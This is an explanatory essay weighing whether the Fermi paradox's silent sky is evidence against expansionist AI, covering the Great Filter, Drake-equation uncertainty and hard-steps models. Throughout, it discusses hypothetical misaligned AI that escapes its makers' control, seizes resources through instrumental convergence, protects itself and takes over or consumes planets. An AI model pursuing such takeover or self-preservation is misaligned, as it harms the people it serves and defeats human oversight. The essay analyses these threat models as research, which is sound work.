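# The Fermi paradox as evidence against expansionist AI

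## The silent sky and the idea of expanding machines

The Fermi paradox is that other civilisations have had many places and a long time in which to arise, yet we have found no sign of any. The Milky Way holds roughly a hundred billion stars and is about ten billion years old. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) notes that with so many stars, even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one would imply many civilisations in this galaxy alone.

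For decades, the people debating the Fermi paradox were mostly astronomers, who argued over what it meant for the search for extraterrestrial life. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up because some of them fear that a very capable AI could acquire matter and energy without limit, first on its home planet and then beyond it. Such a system is an expansionist AI, whatever its goal. If civilisations elsewhere have built machines like that, the machines should by now be spreading between the stars, so the empty sky might be evidence about this danger on Earth.

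The name comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who never published on the subject. In *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones gathered letters from the three surviving people who were at lunch with Fermi at Los Alamos in 1950 when he suddenly asked where everybody was. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, concludes from those letters that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but did not dispute that aliens exist. The letters are weak evidence for this. Only Herbert York attributed such doubts to Fermi, and he told Jones to discount that part of his recollection. York also remembered Fermi calculating that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times over, which is most of the argument now called the Fermi paradox.

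Gray's other, more important complaint is that a paradox in the strict sense ends in a contradiction, and this one does so only if interstellar travel is feasible, the galaxy fills quickly, the Earth would be among the settled worlds and the settlement lasts. Any of these assumptions could be false. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) replies that the problem remains central to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence whatever it is called. Both points seem right. The missing aliens are evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on assumptions like the ones Gray lists.

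### Two observations

The silence consists of two observations, which rule out different things. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) called the absence of intelligent beings from space on Earth now "Fact A". *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) extends this to the Solar System and treats the lack of radio or other signals from far away as a separate constraint. Astronomers call any observable trace of technology, such as a signal, waste heat or an artefact, a technosignature, and they have yet to confirm one from anywhere but Earth.

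A civilisation that stayed on its own planet and broadcast loudly would break the silence without contradicting Fact A. A machine that moved from star to star, dismantling each planet for material and never transmitting, might escape detection by telescopes for a long time, but if it had come here, Earth would no longer exist. Such a machine is an expander, which means any civilisation or machine that spreads between stars or galaxies and transforms what it reaches. An expander need not have living makers.

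In its narrow form, Fact A is very secure, because the Earth, Jupiter and the asteroid belt are still here and look as ordinary physics would have left them. The wider claim, that the Solar System contains no alien object at all, is much less certain. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), calls it an act of faith, given the volume of space involved. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) similarly notes that Robert Freitas looked for probes at some of the gravitationally stable points near the Earth and Moon in the early 1980s and found nothing, but that a great deal of territory remains unsearched. Radio searches also have gaps. For expansionist AI, though, the narrow form matters most. A dead probe under the dust of the Moon would disprove the wider claim, but it would not be the trace of a machine trying to use every atom in the Solar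 System.

### The Hart–Tipler argument

Hart reasoned that if other intelligent beings existed in the galaxy, they would eventually have travelled through space and settled it, as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, Hart concluded that they do not exist. Hart thought starflight was practicable, calculating that a fusion-powered ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have to carry about nine times its own weight in fuel. Hart also argued that aliens' habits, such as preferring contemplation, blowing themselves up or keeping the Earth as a nature reserve, could explain their absence only if they held for every species at every stage of its history, since a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. Hart did not think the aliens could merely be late, either. Crossing the galaxy takes perhaps two million years, and about five thousand spans of that length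 have passed since it formed, so it would be a strange coincidence if the first two starfaring species had appeared within one span of each other.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler proposed sending machines instead of settlers. Gray quotes his description of a "self-replicating universal constructor" that would be about as intelligent as a human. This kind of machine, called a self-replicating probe or a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. A civilisation pays for only a few probes, enough to make sure that one succeeds in another planetary system, and the probes then multiply at no further cost to it. They also don't need a pleasant climate. Tipler thought that probes using the rockets of the day could cover the galaxy in under 300 million years, a small part of its age, and concluded that humans are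 probably alone. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when cutting off NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1981.

Carl Sagan and William Newman attacked Tipler's reasoning in 1983, and the dispute continues. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, starts from the claim that our existence seems to rule out anyone ever having launched an aggressive self-copying probe in the Milky Way. Concluding that nobody else has existed in the Milky Way requires a further premise, that a technological civilisation would sooner or later launch one. Someone who rejects that premise can still accept that no such probe ever flew. Either there was nobody to launch one, or there were civilisations that did not. The second possibility interests people who worry about AI. Kipping also warns against treating machines like living colonists, who may be choosy about which worlds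 they settle.

### The Great Filter

A lifeless planet must go through many steps to give rise to a lasting civilisation that visibly expands across the stars, and the silence implies that something along the way is very hard. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever makes this outcome so unlikely the Great Filter. The chance of completing every step is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Multiplying that chance by the number of stars gives the expected number of expanding civilisations.

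Here is an example with invented numbers, for a galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

| | Starting guess | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A star has a planet with simple life | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Simple life becomes complex | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Complex life produces a technological civilisation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The civilisation becomes an expander | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
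| Civilisations expected in the galaxy | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expanders expected in the galaxy | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The starting guess predicts a hundred expanders. If they have had time to spread, seeing none would take extraordinary luck, so at least one of the probabilities must be too high. The other two columns each lower the expected number to one, which makes an empty galaxy unsurprising. They fit the silence equally well but have very different implications for humanity. An early filter lies mostly before our present stage, so we have already passed it and still have a one in ten chance of expanding. A late filter lies mostly ahead of us, and in the example it leaves a civilisation like ours a one in a thousand chance. That filter could be extinction or a permanent decision never to leave home.

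Finding life on Mars that had arisen there independently would therefore be bad news. It would show that the first step is easy, so some of the difficulty would have to lie in later steps, possibly ones we have yet to take.

Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, applies the same reasoning on a larger scale. We can see more than 10<sup>20</sup> stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter must cut the odds by at least twenty powers of ten. Because the filter is so large, even a small share of it in our future would be grim. If only a tenth of it, counted in powers of ten, still lies ahead, that is two powers of ten, and our chance of ever spreading between the stars is below one per cent. The calculation does not establish where the filter lies, and Hanson is open about not knowing.

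### Machines with a reason to spread

Tipler's probes carried out their builders' instructions, but the worry about AI is that its builders may get the instructions wrong. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, a system far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, so it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The paperclip maximiser has since been the stock example of an expansionist AI whose goal is worthless to its makers.

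An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers would want, and misaligned otherwise. Bostrom's early paper uses an older word, "friendliness", for much the same idea. Whether an AI is aligned doesn't determine how far it will spread. An aligned AI might settle the galaxy on its makers' behalf, while a misaligned one might wreck a single planet and stop there. From Earth, a wave of machines sent by a flourishing civilisation could look just like a wave of machines that had killed their makers.

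An AI that only wants to make paperclips could still have reason to expand into space. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that very different final goals all give an agent reason to gather resources and protect itself, because resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. Greater intelligence would not necessarily lead the AI to give up a goal like making paperclips, since Bostrom also holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is.

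Bostrom's paper also applies the argument to space. Once an AI can build one working self-replicating probe, it can colonize most of the reachable universe with little extra effort. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build more computers for planning and stronger defences. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an AI that faces rivals of similar power, and whether real systems would want to expand at all is disputed.

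### How to weigh a silence

In *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, Williams (2026) reports Kipping's description of the scientific method. The astronomer begins with a guess (destructive machines arise at some rate), works out the consequences (they should have overrun most of the universe by now) and compares them with experience (we exist). Few guesses fail such a test outright, however. Usually an observation is just more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable by dividing the observation's probability if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival is true.

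Suppose you ring a neighbour's doorbell and nobody comes. If the neighbour is out, silence is certain, so its probability is 1. If the neighbour is at home, and answers nine times out of ten, its probability is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, in favour of "out". To use it, multiply it by the odds you would have given beforehand:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

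If you first thought the two equally likely, the odds are now ten to one that the neighbour is out. But strong evidence doesn't always change which possibility is more likely. If the neighbour goes out only one day in twenty, the same evidence moves the odds of being out from 1:19 to 10:19, which still leaves about a two in three chance that the neighbour is at home.

The ratio also depends on how reliable the bell is. If it works only half the time, a neighbour at home will fail to appear 55 per cent of the time, and the ratio drops from 10 to about 1.8.

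The two rival hypotheses are that civilisations which reach our stage usually go on to build expansionist AI, and that they rarely do. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that we see no sign of other civilisations, but they disagree about how probable this silence would be under each hypothesis. There are four main positions.

Some hold that the silence counts against expansionist AI, because many civilisations have probably reached our stage, and if they usually produced such machines, some would have arrived here. Others reply that civilisations are rare. With hardly any to build the machines, we should expect silence whatever AI tends to do, and the ratio is close to 1. Another reply is that the machines may destroy their makers and then stay at home, or may spread and hide. Some also argue that civilisations can only evolve on planets that the machines have not taken apart, so every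 young civilisation will find its own world intact, however common the machines are elsewhere.

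## The argument that silence counts against expansionist AI

At its strongest, the argument that the silence counts against expansionist AI has five premises:

1. Many civilisations have reached roughly our stage, close enough and long enough ago for us to notice what they did next.
2. A good share of them built AI that escaped their control.
3. A good share of those AIs expanded beyond their home planets and kept going.
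4. We would have seen such an expansion from Earth, or it would already have reached us.
5. We have seen nothing, and nothing has reached us.

The five premises are unlikely to all be true. We are surest of the last, so at least one of the others is probably false, or true of far fewer civilisations than it implies. People who use the silence as evidence against expansionist AI reject the second premise or the third. If civilisations are common and we would notice an expansion, either AI rarely escapes its makers or it rarely spreads after escaping.

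Some invented numbers illustrate how strongly the silence can count against the premises. Suppose a thousand civilisations have reached our stage, one in ten loses control of its AI, half of those AIs expand, and we would notice nine expansions in ten. We should then have noticed about 45 expansions, and the chance of noticing none is about one in 10<sup>20</sup>. For that chance to reach one in twenty, the share of civilisations that lose control would have to fall from 10 per cent to below 0.7 per cent. With ten civilisations instead of a thousand, the share would not have to fall, because the chance of noticing no expansion would already be about 63 per cent.

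This calculation assumes that each civilisation's success or failure at expanding is independent of the others'. But a single obstacle could stop all of them. For example, if no machine can survive a journey between stars, a thousand failures would be no more surprising than one.

### Reasons to believe the premises

The premise that there are many civilisations usually rests on the number of stars and on the Copernican principle, the rule of thumb that humanity is not special. It is the least secure premise in the argument, since nobody knows how often life begins.

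*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2012) summarises the worry behind the premise that AI escapes its makers, as people at the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the dangers of AI, then understood it. "UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI, the older term for a misaligned one. On this view, AI will soon greatly surpass humans in every domain and quickly replace them as the dominant force on the planet, and almost all such systems, including those whose makers meant well, will probably be bad for human flourishing. The argument from silence works only if this holds for civilisations in general. If humans are in danger because of something peculiar to them, such as their politics or the way their companies compete, the sky's silence is not evidence for or against that danger.

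Instrumental convergence supports the premise that escaped AI expands, since matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. Hanson's 1998 essay *The Great Filter* had already made a similar argument about all advanced life. He expected an expanding population to fill almost every niche that held usable matter or energy, including backwater solar systems like ours. Once the population had spread too far for any single disaster to destroy it, he thought only a similarly powerful expansion would be likely to stop it. If one colony failed, others would return and try again.

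An AI with a limited goal looks like an exception. A commenter on Lewis's post imagined one told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It could stimulate everyone's brain into permanent bliss, then complete its task by blowing up the Sun and switch itself off. Another commenter replied that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would still send out probes, because they would take few resources and could make sure the job stayed done. That reply won't cover every design, since some systems might stop once success was very probable. But the premise can hold despite many exceptions. If a hundred civilisations lost control of their AI and only one AI in ten spread, there would still be ten expansions.

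The argument assumes that we would notice an expansion whether it was slow or fast. Astronomers could watch a slow one for a very long time. A machine that crossed the galaxy's 100,000 light years at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about a hundred years after the light from its departure, so we would get almost no warning, but we would notice when it reached us. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a more recent post, extends this to the Local Group, our small cluster of galaxies, which contains over a trillion stars. Something moving at nearly the speed of light could cross the group in roughly a thousandth of the age of the universe, so only an expansion that began very late could still be on its way.

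Writers have drawn three conclusions from these premises, often without distinguishing them. The first is that AI takeover, in which an AI seizes control of its makers' world, cannot be the Great Filter. The second is that it is hard to believe in both a late filter and a serious danger from AI. The third and strongest is that AI takeover is less likely than we would otherwise think. Each conclusion needs different support, and one can accept the first without thinking AI any less dangerous.

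### Why AI takeover makes a poor Great Filter

A paperclip maximiser lasts and visibly expands, which is the outcome the Great Filter makes rare. A planet that produces one has therefore passed through the whole filter, even if things went badly for its inhabitants.

Katja Grace, who finished an undergraduate thesis on the Great Filter in 2010, seems to have been the first to make this point. Earlier that year, Hanson had reported another of Grace's arguments in *Very Bad News*. It combined the filter with the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which gives each possible world extra weight in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you. If the filter comes late, more civilisations reach our stage and more observers could be you, so SIA favours a late filter. Hanson wrote that the argument had drastically raised his estimate of the danger to humanity.

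In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace argues that AI does not fit as the great disaster that may lie ahead, though it is an obvious candidate. If humanity creates an AI that goes on to reshape much of the reachable universe, we would be the first civilisation to get that far in roughly our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us. Had anyone else done so, our part of the universe would already look different. All of the filter would therefore have to lie in steps that we have already taken.

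Hanson agreed in his post of 4 November 2010, which estimated the filter at twenty powers of ten or more. He remarked that we would see the paperclips out there. That left less conspicuous disasters, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war or a totalitarian government that stops growth for good. He recommended building refuges, which he thought would protect against most of these dangers but not much against such a government. He still thought nearly all of the filter was most likely behind us.

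Lewis reached the same view from a parenthetical remark in another of Hanson's posts. Hanson was discussing a possible future disaster, which he defined as anything that destroys our ability or inclination to make visible use of the resources around us. He added that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis took this to mean that an unfriendly AI is one of the expanding things whose absence the filter has to explain.

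This conclusion requires only that escaped AI expands and that we would notice it. It holds regardless of how many civilisations there have been or how often they lose control of their AI. Even if humanity were alone in the galaxy and certain to lose control of its AI, takeover would not explain why we see no signs of intelligence elsewhere.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to suppose that AIs destroy their makers and then almost never spread. A commenter on Lewis's post thought this absurd, because it replaces a strange agreement among living civilisations not to colonise the galaxy with an equally strange agreement among robotic ones. The commenter knew of no writer who had made such an argument. Others in the thread pointed to the futurist George Dvorsky and to Wikipedia, whose list of explanations for the Fermi paradox included a badly programmed superintelligence.

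Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, later presented the idea to the intelligence community as a lesson from astrobiology. The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, based on a paper in *Acta Astronautica*, suggests that artificial superintelligence could be a bottleneck that keeps most life from becoming spacefaring. That may be a reason to fear AI, but it explains the silence only if something also stops the machines from expanding, and whatever stops them would then be much of the filter.

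Grace's point became common knowledge on the forums where it first circulated. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2023) concedes that an unfriendly AI cannot be the filter in the normal sense, because the AI is itself a potentially expanding technological civilisation. The post then considers an exception, an AI that travels faster than light. Such an AI could take over the universe before anyone saw it coming, so the only civilisations to observe an empty sky would be those that existed before the first one was built. The logic is sound, but known physics gives no reason to think that anything can travel that fast.

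### A late filter competes with dangerous AI

In a note added to the 2012 post, Lewis argued that the more you believe in a late filter, the less you should believe in AI as the main danger, and vice versa. If the filter lies ahead of us, many civilisations like ours have existed and almost none has produced anything that expands, so expansionist AI cannot be the usual outcome. If it is the usual outcome, there cannot have been many civilisations like ours, because we would see their machines.

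The invented galaxy used earlier to explain the Great Filter shows how sharp the conflict is. With the late filter, a thousand civilisations reach our stage and one becomes an expander. Machines that have overthrown their makers count as expanders too, so the chance that a civilisation like ours ends that way is at most one in a thousand. With the early filter, only ten civilisations reach our stage and one becomes an expander, so the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. A late filter therefore makes takeover by an expansionist AI, such as a paperclip maximiser, very unlikely, but allows almost any other fate for humanity.

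In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) calls the two dangers anti-correlated and suggests that convincing evidence for both might be a reason for optimism.

This conclusion requires more assumptions than the claim about the Great Filter. For the reason already given, the danger from AI has to be one that civilisations share. The late filter also has to strike at or after the point where they would build such an AI. One commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that a filter ahead of us could stop civilisations before that point, either because superintelligent AI is very hard to build or because most civilisations destroy themselves first. Takeover would still be unlikely in that case, but the reason would be that we will probably never build such an AI, which would give no reassurance to people who did come close to building one.

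The conflict also doesn't settle which of the two beliefs to give up. In 2010 Hanson took a late filter seriously because of SIA, so he looked for dangers other than AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Singularity Institute, instead suspected, and hoped, that there was "a hidden rarity factor", meaning some unrecognised reason why civilisations like ours hardly ever arise. In the same discussion, under Lewis's post, another participant observed that a late filter not caused by AI would imply an unidentified risk ahead of us, much more likely than an uncontrolled AI. The reply was that a late filter was a big assumption, "both uncertain and decisive if made".

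That answer seems right. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a late filter should worry less about expansionist AI, but someone whose strongest evidence is about how AI systems behave can equally well conclude that the filter is early. Lewis allowed that a planet might have one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life might have only one chance in ten of safely getting through the arrival of superintelligent AI. In that case, the sky would be empty even though the danger from AI was enormous.

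### Whether takeover itself becomes less likely

Grace went on to claim that the silence makes takeover less likely, at least by an AI that reshapes much of the universe. *SIA says AI is no big threat* argues that because the total filter is so large, we should expect both its past and future parts to be larger than we would have guessed. An AI could take over the reachable universe only if the future part were tiny, so evidence for a larger future filter is evidence against such an AI.

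The inference is like weighing two sealed boxes together. If the pair is heavier than you expected, you should raise your estimate for each box, and raise it more for the box you were less sure about. People are far less sure about the past steps than about the future ones. One of the replies to Lewis argues that it would not be very surprising if fewer than one planet in 10<sup>100</sup> evolved intelligent life, but it would be astonishing if fewer than one civilisation in 10<sup>100</sup> avoided destroying itself. Most of the increase should therefore go to the estimate for the past steps, which does nothing to reduce the risk from AI.

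The invented galaxy gives rough figures for this. Suppose that before looking at the sky you think the starting guess, the early filter and the late filter are equally likely, and that half of all expanders are machines that overthrew their makers. Humanity's chance of building such a machine is then 5 per cent under either the starting guess or the early filter and 0.05 per cent under the late filter, an average of about 3.4 per cent. The silence nearly rules out the starting guess and fits the two filters equally well, so the average falls to about 2.5 per cent. If you had instead given the early filter 80 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each, the estimate would fall only from 4.51 to 4.45 per cent.

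SIA greatly strengthens Grace's conclusion. If we are about to create an AI that takes over the reachable universe, ours must be the only civilisation in the region to have reached this position. Otherwise, there could be many. SIA favours scenarios in proportion to the number of civilisations in our position, so it lowers the odds of the AI scenario by a factor equal to the extra filter that scenario needs in our past. Without SIA, only the much smaller effect of the boxes remains.

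Lewis made the weaker claim that the silence should substantially lower the proportion of existential risk that we attribute to AI. This is easier to defend, but the proportion can fall because other risks have grown. In Grace's argument too, if the future part of the filter is larger than we thought, something other than AI is more likely to stop us. Grace accepts that we are then also less likely to colonise space peacefully.

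*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* reaches the bold conclusion without SIA. It combines the Copernican principle with the idea that trends which look like straight lines on a graph tend to continue. If AI keeps improving on its present trend, it will eventually take the Earth from us and grow until its effects are visible across space. The Copernican principle implies that the same should have happened in countless other places, and we would have seen stars suddenly brighten, dim or vanish. Since we haven't, either we are unique or the trend will not continue.

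The post argues that, unless humans are unique, something must limit the growth of humanity's energy use before it becomes visible from far away. Energy use has already grown by about seven powers of ten. From today's level, it would have to grow by another three to match the energy available to a whole planet, and by about thirteen to match the output of a star. The post expects the limit within the next five to seven powers of ten. It says nobody knows what the limit is, and that it might even be self-annihilation. It recommends worrying about the Great Filter rather than AI systems with an unlimited appetite for resources.

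A commenter on the post objected that this protects the Copernican principle from the evidence. Missing machines are as much evidence against the idea that civilisations are common as they are against dangerous AI, but in the post they are used only as evidence against the AI. The commenter showed that the same method could prove the opposite. Some civilisations must have wanted to expand and none has arrived, so something must have destroyed them all, and AI is a likely cause. That argument fails because it leaves out the missing machines, and the commenter thought the post's argument fails just as badly because it leaves out the missing civilisations. The commenter therefore gave the post's argument zero weight.

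Zero is too low for anyone with good reason to think that civilisations are common, because they have to explain the silence, and fewer expanding machines would be one explanation. For everyone else the objection is strong. The post's author replied that if humans are the exception, we still have to ask why. That is a fair question, but the answer might be a chemical accident four billion years ago, which would not be evidence about AI.

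Another commenter would still prefer humans to be in control when growth reaches its limit, rather than have AI turn the Earth into paperclips first. The author answered that an AI which consumed the Earth would be unlikely to stop before its effects became visible from far away. Whether this is right depends on the limit, because taking over a planet needs far less energy than reshaping a star. If growth always stalls at a hundred thousand times humanity's present energy use, perhaps because the distances between stars are too great, an AI could destroy its makers well before it reached the limit.

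## The reply that civilisations are rare

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that either the Great Filter is early or AI is hard. A sufficiently capable AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter, whatever keeps the sky empty, must act on most planets before anyone there builds one. If such an AI is easy to build, humanity has almost reached that point, and nearly all of the filter is behind us. The closer people come to building one, the less plausible it is that AI is hard.

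Yudkowsky's "hidden rarity factor", from the 2012 discussion under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, would be an early filter. According to one comment there, people at the Singularity Institute had always held that misaligned AI makes the silence more puzzling rather than explaining it. They could fear AI and still expect an empty sky, as long as something else kept civilisations rare.

The post gives an extreme example, in which a planet has one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of producing intelligent life. The observable universe holds about 10<sup>24</sup> stars, so even if each had a suitable planet, we should expect only about 10<sup>-76</sup> other civilisations. We would see an empty sky whether nine civilisations in ten lost control of their AI or only one in ten did, so seeing one would give us no reason to change an estimate of the danger from AI based on other evidence.

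The reply works if civilisations are rare enough that we should expect to see no others. This doesn't require a figure as low as one in 10<sup>100</sup>, which few people would defend. Whether civilisations are rare enough is a question for astronomy, chemistry and biology.

### Why an empty galaxy may be unsurprising

Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors. Most people who use it put in a single best guess for each factor. Published results range from 0.0003 to a hundred million civilisations.

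In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that multiplying best guesses creates the paradox, because it treats each guess as certain even though some of the factors are uncertain by many powers of ten. They replaced each guess with a range.

| Factor in the Drake equation | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
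| Habitable planets in each such system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of habitable planets where life arises | practically 0 to 1 |
| Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The paper introduces the method with a toy galaxy of a hundred billion stars, in which a civilisation arises around a star only if nine things all happen. Each has a probability between 0 and 0.2, with every value in that range equally likely. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives an average of one civilisation per billion stars, or a hundred in the galaxy, and the chance that the galaxy is empty is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Repeatedly drawing each probability at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time. The average is still a hundred civilisations,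 but most of that comes from crowded galaxies.

A smaller example, again with invented numbers, shows what this means for AI. Suppose two factors determine how many expanders a galaxy of a hundred billion stars contains. The past factor is the chance that a star gives rise to a civilisation at our stage, which is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The future factor is the chance that such a civilisation becomes an expander, which is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a thousand. Multiplying the number of stars by the average of each factor gives a prediction of about 2,500 expanders, which would make an empty sky almost impossible. Keeping the possibilities separate gives four equally likely cases.

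| Past factor | Future factor | Expanders expected | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 | practically 1 |
| 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000001 | practically 1 |

An empty sky now has a probability of one half. Seeing one rules out the first two cases and leaves the last two equally likely, so we learn that civilisations are rare but nothing about what they go on to do.

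That result assumes that we are far less certain about the past than about the future. If the lower value of the future factor were one in 10<sup>12</sup> instead of one in a thousand, the second case would also predict an empty sky. Three cases would then remain, two of them with the low future factor, so the probability that the future factor is low would rise from one half to two thirds.

With the ranges in the first table, the mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the probability that we are alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. When they instead drew each factor at random from other people's published estimates, they got 30 and 10 per cent respectively.

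Those figures describe what we should have expected before looking at the sky. The silence raises 52 per cent to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, and 38 per cent to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on the observation used. Hearing nothing from a thousand nearby stars hardly changes either figure. The largest increases come from the absence of any settlement, which is much stronger evidence because settlers would have had time to cross the galaxy.

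The silence also lowers the estimates of the individual factors by very different amounts. It cuts the median for the share of planets where life arises by up to 37 powers of ten, but the median time for which a civilisation stays detectable by about half at most. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct, and that pessimism based on it is unfounded. By the same reasoning, it is little reason to worry less about expansionist AI. They say their conclusion would change if the uncertainty about the past factors were less than seven powers of ten, or if there were radical uncertainty about whether civilisations become detectable.

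### Objections to the estimate for life's origin

Nearly all of this comes from one row of the table, the origin of life. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about this one leaves a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The paper models the origin of life as a random event. Its central estimate of the rate is one event per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

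The argument for so wide a range starts with how little is known about where life began. The right chemistry might have filled an ocean or only a few thin films near hot rock, a difference of about twenty powers of ten. The rate of the crucial reactions is even less certain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* compares the problem to protein folding. A protein of moderate size that changed shape at random would take over 10<sup>200</sup> times the age of the universe to reach the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured those that do. There was no evolution before life began, and nobody knows what took its place.

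Critics doubt that protein folding is a useful guide, because early life may have relied on undiscovered catalysts that could have sped up the chemistry enormously. They also object that widening the uncertainty mostly adds very low values, since the share of planets with life cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. Discovering another way life might have begun should make life seem more common, but if the discovery widens the range, the model makes life seem rarer.

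If we change only this row, so that life arises on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy falls to about 20 per cent. Being alone in the observable universe becomes practically impossible, because even with the lowest value in every row, it would contain around a thousand civilisations.

But a floor of one in a hundred needs a justification too. Some people have tried to base one on how early life appeared on Earth. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) examines a calculation by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, who concluded with 95 per cent confidence that life arises on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets. They started by treating every percentage as equally likely. This seemingly neutral assumption gives all rates below one in a thousand a combined probability of one in a thousand before any evidence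 is considered. The 2008 paper calls this overconfident and prefers a starting point that leaves even the order of magnitude open.

*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) proposes a different prior, which spreads belief more evenly over extremely small probabilities, and derives from it only a 15 per cent chance that life has arisen on any other planet in the universe.

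The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, since they mostly reflect each author's assumptions about chemistry that nobody understands. The more modest claim still holds, because restoring the paradox would require ruling out extremely small values for every past factor, and nobody has done that.

### Hard steps and a late arrival

The physicist Brandon Carter had offered another argument for rarity in 1983, and it needs no estimate of how life began. Carter noticed that human evolution and the ageing of the Sun take similar lengths of time, though the two processes seem to have nothing to do with each other. Humans appeared about four and a half billion years after the Earth formed, and on current estimates the brightening Sun will end complex life here in roughly another billion.

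If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should probably find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match between the two timescales would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, so on most planets the star dies before intelligence evolves. Intelligent observers exist only on the few planets where intelligence evolved in time, and on most of those it will have evolved late in the star's life.

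Carter's explanation was that evolution has to get through a few "hard steps", which are developments that intelligent life requires and that typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and human intelligence.

Suppose there are two hard steps, each of which takes 100 billion years on average, and a planet stays habitable for five billion years. Only about one planet in 800 will complete both steps in time. On those planets, the steps come on average about one third and two thirds of the way through the habitable period. If each step took a trillion years on average instead, only about one planet in 80,000 would succeed, but the average timing on those planets would be about the same, so their inhabitants could not tell from the dates how lucky they had been.

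The chance of having completed *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. The time left over averages the habitable period divided by *n* + 1. Four hard steps in five billion years would leave one billion, which is about what the Earth has. Carter thought the Earth had another five billion years and so counted only one or two steps. Later estimates run to five or six steps, and as many as twelve would still fit.

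Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of steps at four (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and used their dates to estimate how difficult each one was. They treated every power of ten as equally likely for the average time a step takes, between the time of one bacterial division and 10<sup>19</sup> years. They also took into account that we could only observe a planet where all the steps had succeeded.

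With only two steps, life and intelligence, over 90 per cent of the probability fell on combinations that give an Earth-like planet less than a one in 100 chance of completing both in time. With all four steps, between 74 and 89 per cent of the probability, depending on the dates, fell on combinations that give a chance of less than one in 10<sup>24</sup>. At those odds, we would probably be the only civilisation in the observable universe.

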